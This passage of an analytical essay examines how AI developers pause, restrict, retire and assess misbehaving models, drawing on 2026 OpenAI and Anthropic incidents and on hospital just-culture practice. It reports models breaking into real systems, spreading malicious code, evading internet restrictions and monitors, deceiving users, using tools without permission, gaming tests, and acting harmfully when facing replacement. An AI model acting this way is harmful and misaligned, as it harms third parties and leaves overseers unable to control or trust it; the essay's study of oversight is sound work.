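Closer monitoring can cover the whole sequence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors read the model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. A violation could therefore continue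 for an hour after it is spotted even if both targets are met, a long time for software. The monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

A developer can prevent misuse by limiting who may use a model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, OpenAI sorts security professionals into tiers by how thoroughly it has verified them, and higher tiers get more capable models. Verifying users does not prevent harmful actions that no user requested, since a verified customer's agent can delete the wrong files as easily as anyone else's.

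A pause prevents all of these harms while it lasts, but it also stops all the useful work. Pausing training can also prevent immediate harm, because models in training run code and use tools, so they can do damage before release. The model does not improve during a pause unless the developer uses the time to change it.

### How a clinician gets privileges back

Hospitals restrict clinicians in similar ways. A hospital grants a surgeon *privileges*, which are permissions to perform particular procedures. If too many of her gallbladder operations lead to complications, the hospital can suspend her privilege for that procedure while she keeps the rest. She retrains, then operates with an experienced colleague in the room who can take over. If an agreed number of operations go well, the hospital restores the privilege.

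Ten operations in a row without a complication are weak evidence by themselves, because they are compatible with a true complication rate of up to 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The hospital can accept so few because the colleague also sees how the surgeon works and can ask her to explain her decisions. A developer has less insight into a model but can collect far more cases. About 30,000 sessions without a failure would support a failure rate below one in 10,000, provided the sessions resemble the unrestricted work and nobody overlooks a failure.

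Restriction makes the resemblance hard to achieve. A supervised surgeon still performs the real operation, but an agent without a delete command never has to decide whether to delete something, which is the decision it got wrong. Human approval and monitoring are closer to supervised practice because the agent still attempts the whole task. The developer could measure how often reviewers reject proposed deletions, then let the agent delete backed-up files without approval, and extend that permission only if the rejection rate stays low.

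A surgeon can't fake skill in front of a colleague, but a careless surgeon can take more care while being watched. Most restrictions on misbehaving models concern conduct rather than skill, so the developer also needs to know how the model behaves when it has no sign that anyone is watching. If the developer retrains the model during the restriction, any clean record from before the retraining belongs to an earlier version, whereas the surgeon who returns to work is the same person the colleague watched.

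A developer could justify lifting a restriction by showing that the model no longer tends to misbehave, which requires held-out tests with the restriction switched off, in a simulation where failures do no harm. The developer could instead show that something else now prevents the harm, by attacking the new barrier and finding that it holds. When hospitals lift a restriction on a surgeon, they mostly rely on the surgeon having improved. In 2026 AI developers relied more on new barriers, so when they said they were resuming, they were often replacing a broad restriction with a narrower one.

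### The pauses of 2026

The table shows six restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed that year. Most of the details come from the companies' own posts, including OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The details of the September pause come from IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

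| What the company restricted | Trigger | Measure | Duration | Condition for lifting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's internal long-running model | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | Pause in internal use | Not stated; over several weeks before July 20 | New safeguards, tested on past failures |
| OpenAI's research and training, summer | Its agents' attack on another company in July | Pause in some tool use and training | Two weeks for some training; until August 28 for the largest run | New security requirements and more evidence of alignment |
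| OpenAI's most capable models, September | A model in training reached the internet | Pause in training, evaluation and tool use | 11 days | A verified fix and further simulated attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber skills | Critical level of capability | Access for selected users | Open-ended | No stated test; access widens in stages |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Claude models reached real systems | Halt to internal and external tests | From July 23; both running again by August 31 | Stronger isolation and live monitoring |
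| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | The same incidents | Pause in reinforcement learning | Several weeks; longer for some | A new monitor, and manual review for some |

OpenAI's long-running model had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. Its persistence made it useful, but it also kept trying to get around barriers where earlier models had given up. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that can pause a session until the user has checked it. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

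This is better evidence about the monitor than about the model, which still attempted actions that the monitor had to catch. OpenAI gave no counts, and the cases came from failures it already knew about. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop in its working environment, but it timed out. Under just culture, the timeout would not matter because the model made the same choice either way, though the command's limited reach may still justify the label. The weeks after access returned were a fairer test because they involved new work, and OpenAI reported no serious circumvention during that time.

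The summer pause followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then decided separately when each type of work could resume. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. About three weeks later, a model in training got past a restriction on its internet access.

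OpenAI's two conditions for ending the September pause both concerned the barrier. OpenAI did not require evidence that its models had become less inclined to look for a way around one. It did decide not to train the model involved any further, even though, according to IANS, the training score had correctly penalized the behavior.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now practice on stored web pages, because the company considers live internet access too risky given the current state of alignment and monitoring. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defenses and fixed the flaws they found.

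*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes more weaknesses, which the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found in a review earlier in the year and reported in October. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

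### How Anthropic restarted its tests and training

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began reviewing old transcripts and saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It restarted internal tests after adding a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

Outside testers had to commit to a longer set of practices. They must check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, monitor the model throughout, and state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". To remove a cause of misbehavior as well as contain it, they should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents faced with an impossible task often look for another way to complete it.

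Penalties can teach a model to hide misbehavior, so Anthropic modified the classifier for training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, but some environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier.

Besides containing a model, a pause can change what later models learn. In an earlier freeze, in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged over 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and exploitable scoring, and put them back only once they were fixed. Anthropic acknowledges that some flawed environments still got through.

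The company has since paused for other reasons. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes a delay of more than a month in the first stage of training a new model, to protect its weights from theft. After Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a further delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A minimum length gives engineers time to work, but outsiders can't tell from it what the company must achieve before the delay ends.

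### Limiting who may use Astra's cyber skills

A capability, rather than a failure, prompted the limits on GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

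OpenAI limited Astra because it was so skilled, whereas a hospital suspends a surgeon's privilege because she has shown too little skill. Further proof of Astra's competence would therefore be a reason to keep the limits. The evidence relevant to lifting them is about who the users are and how reliably the model refuses everyone else.

Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards still have to stop the rest, about one request in 12. OpenAI therefore planned to give advanced access first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through Daybreak, its program for security professionals.

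Access has since widened. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that a limited number of customers received GPT-6 Cyber in November, with extra identity checks and monitoring. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* explains that the model is a version of Astra trained to stay within the targets a researcher has authorized. OpenAI later offered it to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* adds that NATO and several European cyber agencies have access to its cyber models.

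OpenAI combined retraining with checks on users, which is a stronger basis for wider access than either alone. But the published evidence that the retraining works comes mainly from the company's own tests. Some security researchers also object that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use openly available models with the safeguards removed.

### Why restriction cannot stand in for correction

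A restriction can leave a model's disposition to misbehave in place. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol very hard cyber tasks in a simulation that also contained tempting targets outside the task. Without its production safeguards, the model tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests. Another model, Astra, never did, which suggests that OpenAI had changed the disposition itself, at least in settings like these.

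OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But at the time, its monitoring did not cover all research and training runs that used tools.

Persistence makes barriers less reliable too. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. A model that gives up after one attempt gets through 1 per cent of the time, but one that makes 100 attempts gets through 63 per cent of the time. A model that learns from its failed attempts could do better still. Several different barriers reduce the risk, provided that no single flaw defeats them all.

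Strict barriers also remove chances to see whether the model has improved. If a model trains entirely offline, developers cannot observe whether it would leave real websites alone. Simulations can supply some of the missing evidence, but Anthropic says its audits before release did not detect misalignment as severe as the 2026 incidents revealed. It has since added tests that target the behavior, including a misconfigured task with no permitted solution.

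The company that bears the cost of a restriction usually decides whether to lift it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that leaves a lot to judgment. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. If a developer published its restart conditions at the start of a pause and let outside evaluators check them before restarting, it would find it harder to relax the standard as the costs grew.

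## Retirement: rejecting a model instead of retraining it

When a developer can neither correct a model nor rely on the barriers around it, the developer can stop using the model. This prevents further harm from the model if the developer controls every copy, but it may not fix whatever made it misbehave. A nurse who replaces a dismissed colleague has had a different education and has different habits, but a retired model's replacement usually comes from the same company and has had much of the same training, so it may well have the same fault.

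### What each form of retirement removes

A developer can decide not to release a model or take a released one out of service. Either way, it can keep or delete the weights. It usually then offers users an earlier version or a successor.

| Form | What it stops | Where the cause may survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not releasing the model | Harm to the public, though staff may still use the model internally | Training data, scoring rules and sister models |
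| Withdrawing it from service | Further harm, if nobody else holds a copy | The same places |
| Deleting the weights | Later theft, misuse or accidental reuse | Training data and scoring rules, which could produce a similar model |
| Returning to an earlier version | Faults that arrived after that version | Anything the earlier version already had |
| Replacing it with a successor | Faults peculiar to the old weights | Whatever data, scoring rules or starting weights the two models share |

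In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o within days of an update that had made the model excessively flattering. This worked because the update had introduced the problem.

Suppose instead that a coding agent learned to tamper with tests in March, and the developer notices in June, after two more updates. The May version also tampers, so going back to it wouldn't fix the problem. The developer has to check older versions until it finds one that doesn't tamper, which is possible only if it kept them.

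Training a successor has a similar weakness. Suppose a model learned to cheat in training environments with exploitable scoring, like some environments that Anthropic flagged in April 2026. If the developer retires that model and trains the next one in the same environments without fixing them, it should expect more cheating.

### Choosing between models and training them

There is also a statistical argument for discarding a model, even when retraining it would be cheaper. Alignment researchers have debated this argument since 2025. It depends on the difference between using a test to choose among models and using the same test to train them.

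Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, one that behaves as intended even where nobody checks. Only 10 per cent of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, for aligned and misaligned models alike. If it trained 100 models, each on a different idea, it would expect these results:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
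| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

If the developer trains one model at a time, discards each one that fails and releases the first that passes, the released model has a 50 per cent chance (9 in 18) of being aligned. Since 18 per cent of models pass, the developer has to train about 5.6 models on average (1/0.18).

Now suppose the developer keeps training each failing model until it passes. If the test is easy to evade, a small change to the weights may make a model pass without fixing its misalignment. All 100 models then pass, but only 10 are aligned, so the chance of releasing an aligned one is about 10 per cent, the same as with no test.

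A hospital could have the same problem when it tests applicants with a question about drug doses. Applicants who answer correctly without notice can probably calculate doses. But if the hospital publishes the question and lets applicants try until they succeed, many will memorize the answer.

The 50 per cent figure follows from the assumptions, but the 10 per cent figure is a guess about what training would do. Experiments have found that training against misbehavior sometimes hides it and sometimes removes it. If models can pass the test as easily by becoming aligned as by evading it, some of the 81 failing models will become aligned.

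The calculation for rejection is an application of Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Here it is 0.9/0.1, or 9, which turns odds of 10 to 90 into even odds. A second test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 9 again, which makes the chance of alignment 90 per cent. Only 9 in 100 models would pass both tests, so the developer would have to train about 11 to get one that does.

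This assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a misaligned model that passes the first is no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the second. Two sets of questions written by the same team would probably not be independent.

Rejection also needs a reasonable supply of aligned models and a reasonably good test. If 1 per cent of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2 per cent chance.

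### Objections to the argument

The calculation assumes that each training idea has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. But researchers read each other's work and train similar models on similar data, so their ideas may well succeed or fail together.

In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that all the ideas work and a 90 per cent chance that none do. If the first model passes the test, the chance that it is aligned is 50 per cent. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10 per cent. If the third model is the first to pass, the chance is about 1 per cent, because two failures strongly suggest that none of the ideas work. A developer who keeps rejecting models until one passes will always get a pass eventually, but the released model will be aligned 10 per cent of the time on average, the same as if the developer had released the first model untested.

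Reality is presumably between the two cases. But the calculation means that anyone judging a released model should know how many earlier models failed the same test. It also suggests that the failures are better used to work out which training ideas are bad and drop them.

Another objection is that repeated selection gradually turns into training. A developer who sees why one model failed will try something similar that might pass. For example, Chen and colleagues' agents selected a prompt-injection method on a single benchmark, and it barely helped on a second one.

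Even simple retesting can let a misaligned model through. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of passing each time, it has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A developer should therefore count every attempt and keep at least one test unused until the end. Selection still undermines a test much less than training does, because a few pass-or-fail results contain little information, while training adjusts billions of weights toward a better score.

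The formula also shows when a developer would do better to train on the test. Suppose this training makes every model pass, which leaves the test worthless, but raises the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent. That is higher than the 50 per cent from rejection, and the developer trains one model instead of an average of 5.6. Such an improvement seems most plausible early in training, before the model is capable enough to pass without behaving well. It may be less likely later, when the model's dispositions are harder to change and it has more ways to evade the test.

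A developer with several methods of detecting misbehavior can train against some and hold out the others, but training against one may make the others less effective. To check, researchers could train a model with a known misbehavior against a single method, then measure how much less often it misbehaves and what share of the remaining misbehavior the other methods detect. If that share is much lower than before training, the methods are too similar to be split between training and testing.

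### Keeping the chain of thought out of training

OpenAI tries to keep one such signal, the chain of thought, out of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes reinforcement learning guidelines that the company published on September 29, 2026. Under these guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could otherwise teach the model to hack without mentioning it, hiding the hack from monitors that read the reasoning.

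The guidelines still recommend penalizing the hacking itself, so the model's actions affect its score while its written reasoning stays available as a separate check. The guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognize that they are being tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how people use the models afterwards.

A developer can break a rule like this by accident. On May 7, 2026, according to the community post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, OpenAI disclosed that some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models had let the chain of thought affect the reward, against its policy. OpenAI said it had fixed the fault and saw no clear signs that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. It asked three outside groups to review its analysis.

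Outside review is useful here because the damage is hard to see from the model's reasoning alone. The reasoning looks clean whether the model has stopped hacking or has only stopped writing about it. Investigators have to compare the reasoning with what the model did, preferably on tasks where they already know a hack is available.

### What OpenAI retired with GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on September 28 that it would not. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what work it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model showed more deception in internal tests than earlier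 models and used outside tools and services without asking permission.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", and said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. An agent that keeps trying after an error is more useful, but it may also take unauthorized steps, such as logging in with a password it happens to find. The failure may have been caused by training that rewarded persistence without penalizing such steps enough. A successor trained under the same scoring would probably learn the same behavior.

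Although OpenAI rejected the model, it planned to use the same *base model* for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget. A base model comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Later stages turn it into an assistant or agent. Jain said OpenAI would look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behavior.

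OpenAI retired one finished version and went back to an earlier stage to train again. This removes the cause of the deception if it came from the later training and OpenAI finds and fixes the part of that training that caused it. If the tendency was already in the base model, every successor starts with it and the new training has to correct it.

OpenAI later described the decision more mildly. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had already moved on to another version, although this wording suggests a delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before. OpenAI compared the new model's performance with that of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, skipping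 the rejected version.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the new Astra its frontier model for the hardest projects. If it was built on the same base model, as the September plan suggests, it was a second attempt from the same starting point. Reusing a base model makes repeated attempts much cheaper, but it also makes them more alike, so a pass after a failure is weaker evidence.

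If the training that rewards the correct behavior scored the same things as the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a better result on those tests is weak evidence of aligned behavior, and OpenAI would need other tests that it had kept out of training. The company says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It also prepares *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A safety case for a successor would be more convincing if it listed the versions that failed and the tests that had played no part in training.

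### When a court or regulator orders it

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. A company that can reject a model can also decide alone to release one, and its revenue may depend on the choice.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these fines.

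The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as keeping one that is in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recalling it as getting it back from customers or disabling it. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, switching it off does both. But if the developer has published the weights, it can't retrieve or disable the copies that people have saved.

If a provider commits to measures that reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter without ordering a recall. A developer facing a recall could therefore offer to retrain or restrict the model instead. The Commission would then have to judge whether that was enough, which is hard if the developer ran all the tests.

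These powers apply to products on the market, so they would have been of little use against GPT-6.1 Astra, which was never released, and they do little about harm done during training or testing. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has tried to intervene at an earlier stage by petitioning a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

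The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey examine what court orders can achieve in *Remedies for Robots* (2019). Many legal remedies rely on the defendant fearing a penalty or feeling disgraced by it. A robot responds to a penalty only if it is designed to take the penalty into account. Lemley and Casey discuss shutting a machine down as a possible "robot death penalty". A shutdown can prevent further harm, but it doesn't compensate the victim or deter other machines.

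An order to withdraw a model may still deter its developer, who loses the revenue. How much it deters depends on the size of that loss, which is small if the company was about to replace the model anyway.

Such an order can also do harm. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars kills 5 people over a distance in which human drivers would kill 10. If a court takes the fleet off the road after a fatal crash and people drive the same distance themselves, 10 people die instead of 5. Just culture warns against judging by the outcome for a similar reason. The relevant comparison is with whatever would replace the model, which for a language model might be an older version, a competitor's product or a person.

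### The cost to users and researchers

Retiring a model is least disruptive before release, when no customer depends on it. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, users would have had it for between two and a half and seven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra arrived. Once a model is in service, businesses write instructions and tests around its behavior, and withdrawing it means they have to check the replacement from the beginning. But the expense and complexity of keeping old models running grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025).

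Deleting the weights also destroys evidence. Investigators can no longer replay an incident or test the model for a trigger discovered later. Anthropic has committed to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models put into significant internal use after it was made. A model rejected before either stage isn't covered, although it may be the most useful one for studying how a fault arose.

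Outside researchers have started to get access to this kind of material. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors on November 16, 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. It will have access to selected unreleased models and to *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, which researchers can use to look for when a behavior first appeared. As thezvi points out, this is less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

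Anthropic also preserves models because it hopes that doing so will make them less likely to behave badly when they face retirement. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no legitimate way to prevent it. The scenarios were fictional, but the results suggest that the prospect of retirement can make a model's behavior worse, much as fear of punishment can make a nurse hide an error. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express about future models, but doesn't promise to act on them.

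The case for deletion is strongest when a stolen copy of the model could do great damage. Keeping the model encrypted and offline reduces that risk and preserves the evidence. Sometimes the law requires deletion for reasons unrelated to the model's behavior. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, delete facial-recognition models built with its users' photos because the company had misled those users about how it handled their data.

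### How strong the evidence must be

Because withdrawing a model is expensive, the people who decide on it will want evidence they can understand. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that this means evidence of what the model did. If a tool that reads a model's internal calculations indicates deception but nobody can point to a harmful act, managers probably won't take a profitable product out of service, even if the tool is well tested.

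Such tools can still help investigators find a prompt on which the model plainly misbehaves. Redwood Research cautions that an investigator who searches hard enough might make any model look misaligned. Investigators who report misconduct should therefore state how many prompts they tried and how ordinary the successful one was. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported failures were easier to act on because testers could compare the model's actions with its instructions and with its own account of what it had done.

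The evidence needed to reject a model also depends on how often the developer's training works. In the example with 100 models, 81 of the 82 that failed were misaligned, so one failed test was good grounds for rejection. If 90 of the 100 had been aligned, the same test would have failed 9 aligned models and 9 misaligned ones, and half the rejections would have been mistakes. A developer that has good reason to trust its training should run a second, independent test before it discards a model.

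A developer can restrict a model while deciding whether to retire it. Before release, a mistaken rejection wastes a training run and some time, so a developer can reasonably reject a model on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw one that customers use. The developer could also decide before testing which results would lead it to reject the model. Otherwise it will have to set the standard after seeing the results, with a release date to meet.

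## A worked case: Claude models that broke into real systems

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organizations, and it investigated them in enough detail for just culture to be applied to them. All four happened during hacking exercises that an outside partner had built to measure the models' skills. In each exercise, a Claude model had to attack a fictional target and find a secret there, called the *flag*. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open.

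Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with its testing partner. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes the first diagnosis, "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). On this view, the models mistook real targets for part of the simulation and attacked them. That would be an honest error, and the main remedy would be to fix the tests.

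Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now found *biased reasoning* and *recklessness* in the models themselves. Biased reasoning means reading evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The models had regularly said in their chains of thought that the internet was simulated, and the company had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

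The first search had also missed some records. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

### Rerunning the decision

Much of the new evidence came from *resampling*, a method that investigators can't use on people. Researchers cut off the record of an incident at a chosen point, edit what the model had seen up to then, and let the model continue from there many times. They compare how often it takes the harmful step with and without the edit.

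Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the internet was fake. Researchers reran the episode, adding stronger signs that the internet was real just before the model settled on its plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of reruns, the same as before. The model's statements about the target therefore had little bearing on what it did next.

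In another experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

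Resampling has weaknesses. An edited record may look unnatural to the model, and a rerun that starts partway through may continue harmful behavior already in the record. AI graders classified most of the results, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves.

### Sorting the incidents by Marx's definitions

Anthropic did not use Marx's categories, so applying them to its three main incidents is a matter of interpretation.

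The internal research model, which Anthropic did not intend to release, comes closest to honest error. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet, ran a long series of checks on whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then mistook neighboring machines for other competitors' practice targets and broke into one. When it later recognized the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

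The model did check, which a careless person would not have done, but reruns make its conduct look worse. When separate copies of the model were shown each piece of evidence by itself, they took 66 per cent of it as a sign of the real internet, compared with only 31 per cent for the model during the incident. When Anthropic reran the record from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would have had a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have gone on indefinitely. The misreading was an honest error, but the break-in was closer to at-risk behavior, because the model chose to act on a belief it had good reason to doubt.

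Claude Opus 4.7's conduct is a clearer case of at-risk behavior, which Marx defines as taking a risk that one mistakenly believes to be justified. The model failed to find the flag in the practice system, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It wrote that the site was real but attacked it anyway, downloading users' data and deleting an account. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether it had permission, it said yes in 75 per cent of its answers. When they then asked who had given permission, it always answered that it had none.

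The reruns support this reading. Evidence that the company was a long-established business reduced how often Opus 4.7 engaged with the site only slightly, from 69 to about 67 per cent of reruns. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator stopped the model completely.

Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. It published malicious code in a public software library, expecting its target to install it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and not acceptable, but it then convinced itself that the internet was probably simulated. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a company's live database.

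Several results point to recklessness. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79 per cent of the evidence came from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly acknowledged this in about 1 per cent of its actions. When researchers paused it shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88 per cent of answers, but later in the attack it did so in nearly none. It admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when told that the operators would not read its answer, and 13 per cent of the time otherwise.

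However, Marx's definition requires conscious disregard of the risk, and the evidence for that is weaker. When the researchers added a clear statement that the host was on the live internet, Mythos 5 never published the code by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that read its internal calculations suggested some unspoken doubt, but the company considers those results inconclusive.

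Recklessness in Marx's sense is therefore likely but unproven. The European aviation rules would support a firmer conclusion, because their test is whether the risk was obvious, and copies of the same model recognized most of the evidence of that risk.

| Model | What it said about the target | What stopped it in reruns | Closest category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | A statement, placed in its own reasoning, that the target was real | Honest error, then at-risk behavior |
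| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | An explicit prohibition | At-risk behavior |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | An unambiguous statement that the host was real | Probably recklessness |

A separate incident strengthens the case against Mythos 5. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and deliberately gave it internet access. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model often acknowledged the risk of harm and continued.

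According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), a warning given before the attack about harm to real people cut the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 began it from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2 per cent of reruns, and in 5 per cent when researchers added evidence that the people were real. It therefore responded to a recognized risk before the attack began, as someone engaged in at-risk behavior might, but hardly at all afterwards.

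Anthropic uses "recklessness" more broadly than Marx does, since it doesn't require the model to have recognized the risk. The company calls Opus 4.7's attack reckless even though the model generally said it had permission. Reading the word in Marx's sense would put Opus 4.7 in the wrong category.

The amount of damage doesn't match the categories either. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's code belonged to security companies, which install new software in isolation to check it. Opus 4.7 took user data from a real company and deleted one user's account. A scheme that scored the damage, like the Texas hospital's, might well have treated Opus 4.7 more harshly.

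### A literal substitution test

In Reason's substitution test, investigators judge whether a similar colleague might have made the same error. They can actually run this test on models. Anthropic gave other Claude models the incident records up to just before a harmful step and let each take one turn.

In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it held back about 23 per cent of the time, while most of the other models held back more than half the time. Opus 4.7 held back in about 17 per cent of reruns from its own decision point, but most of the other models also went ahead more often than not. Since its peers might well have made the same mistake, under just culture attention shifts from Opus 4.7 to how Anthropic trains and tests its models in general. In reruns of the internal model's record, some models held back about 85 per cent of the time and others almost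 never did.

This comparison is rough because each model was continuing another model's work and had only one turn. It also has the weakness of the original test, since a whole family of models can share a bad habit.

### Did the remedies differ by category?

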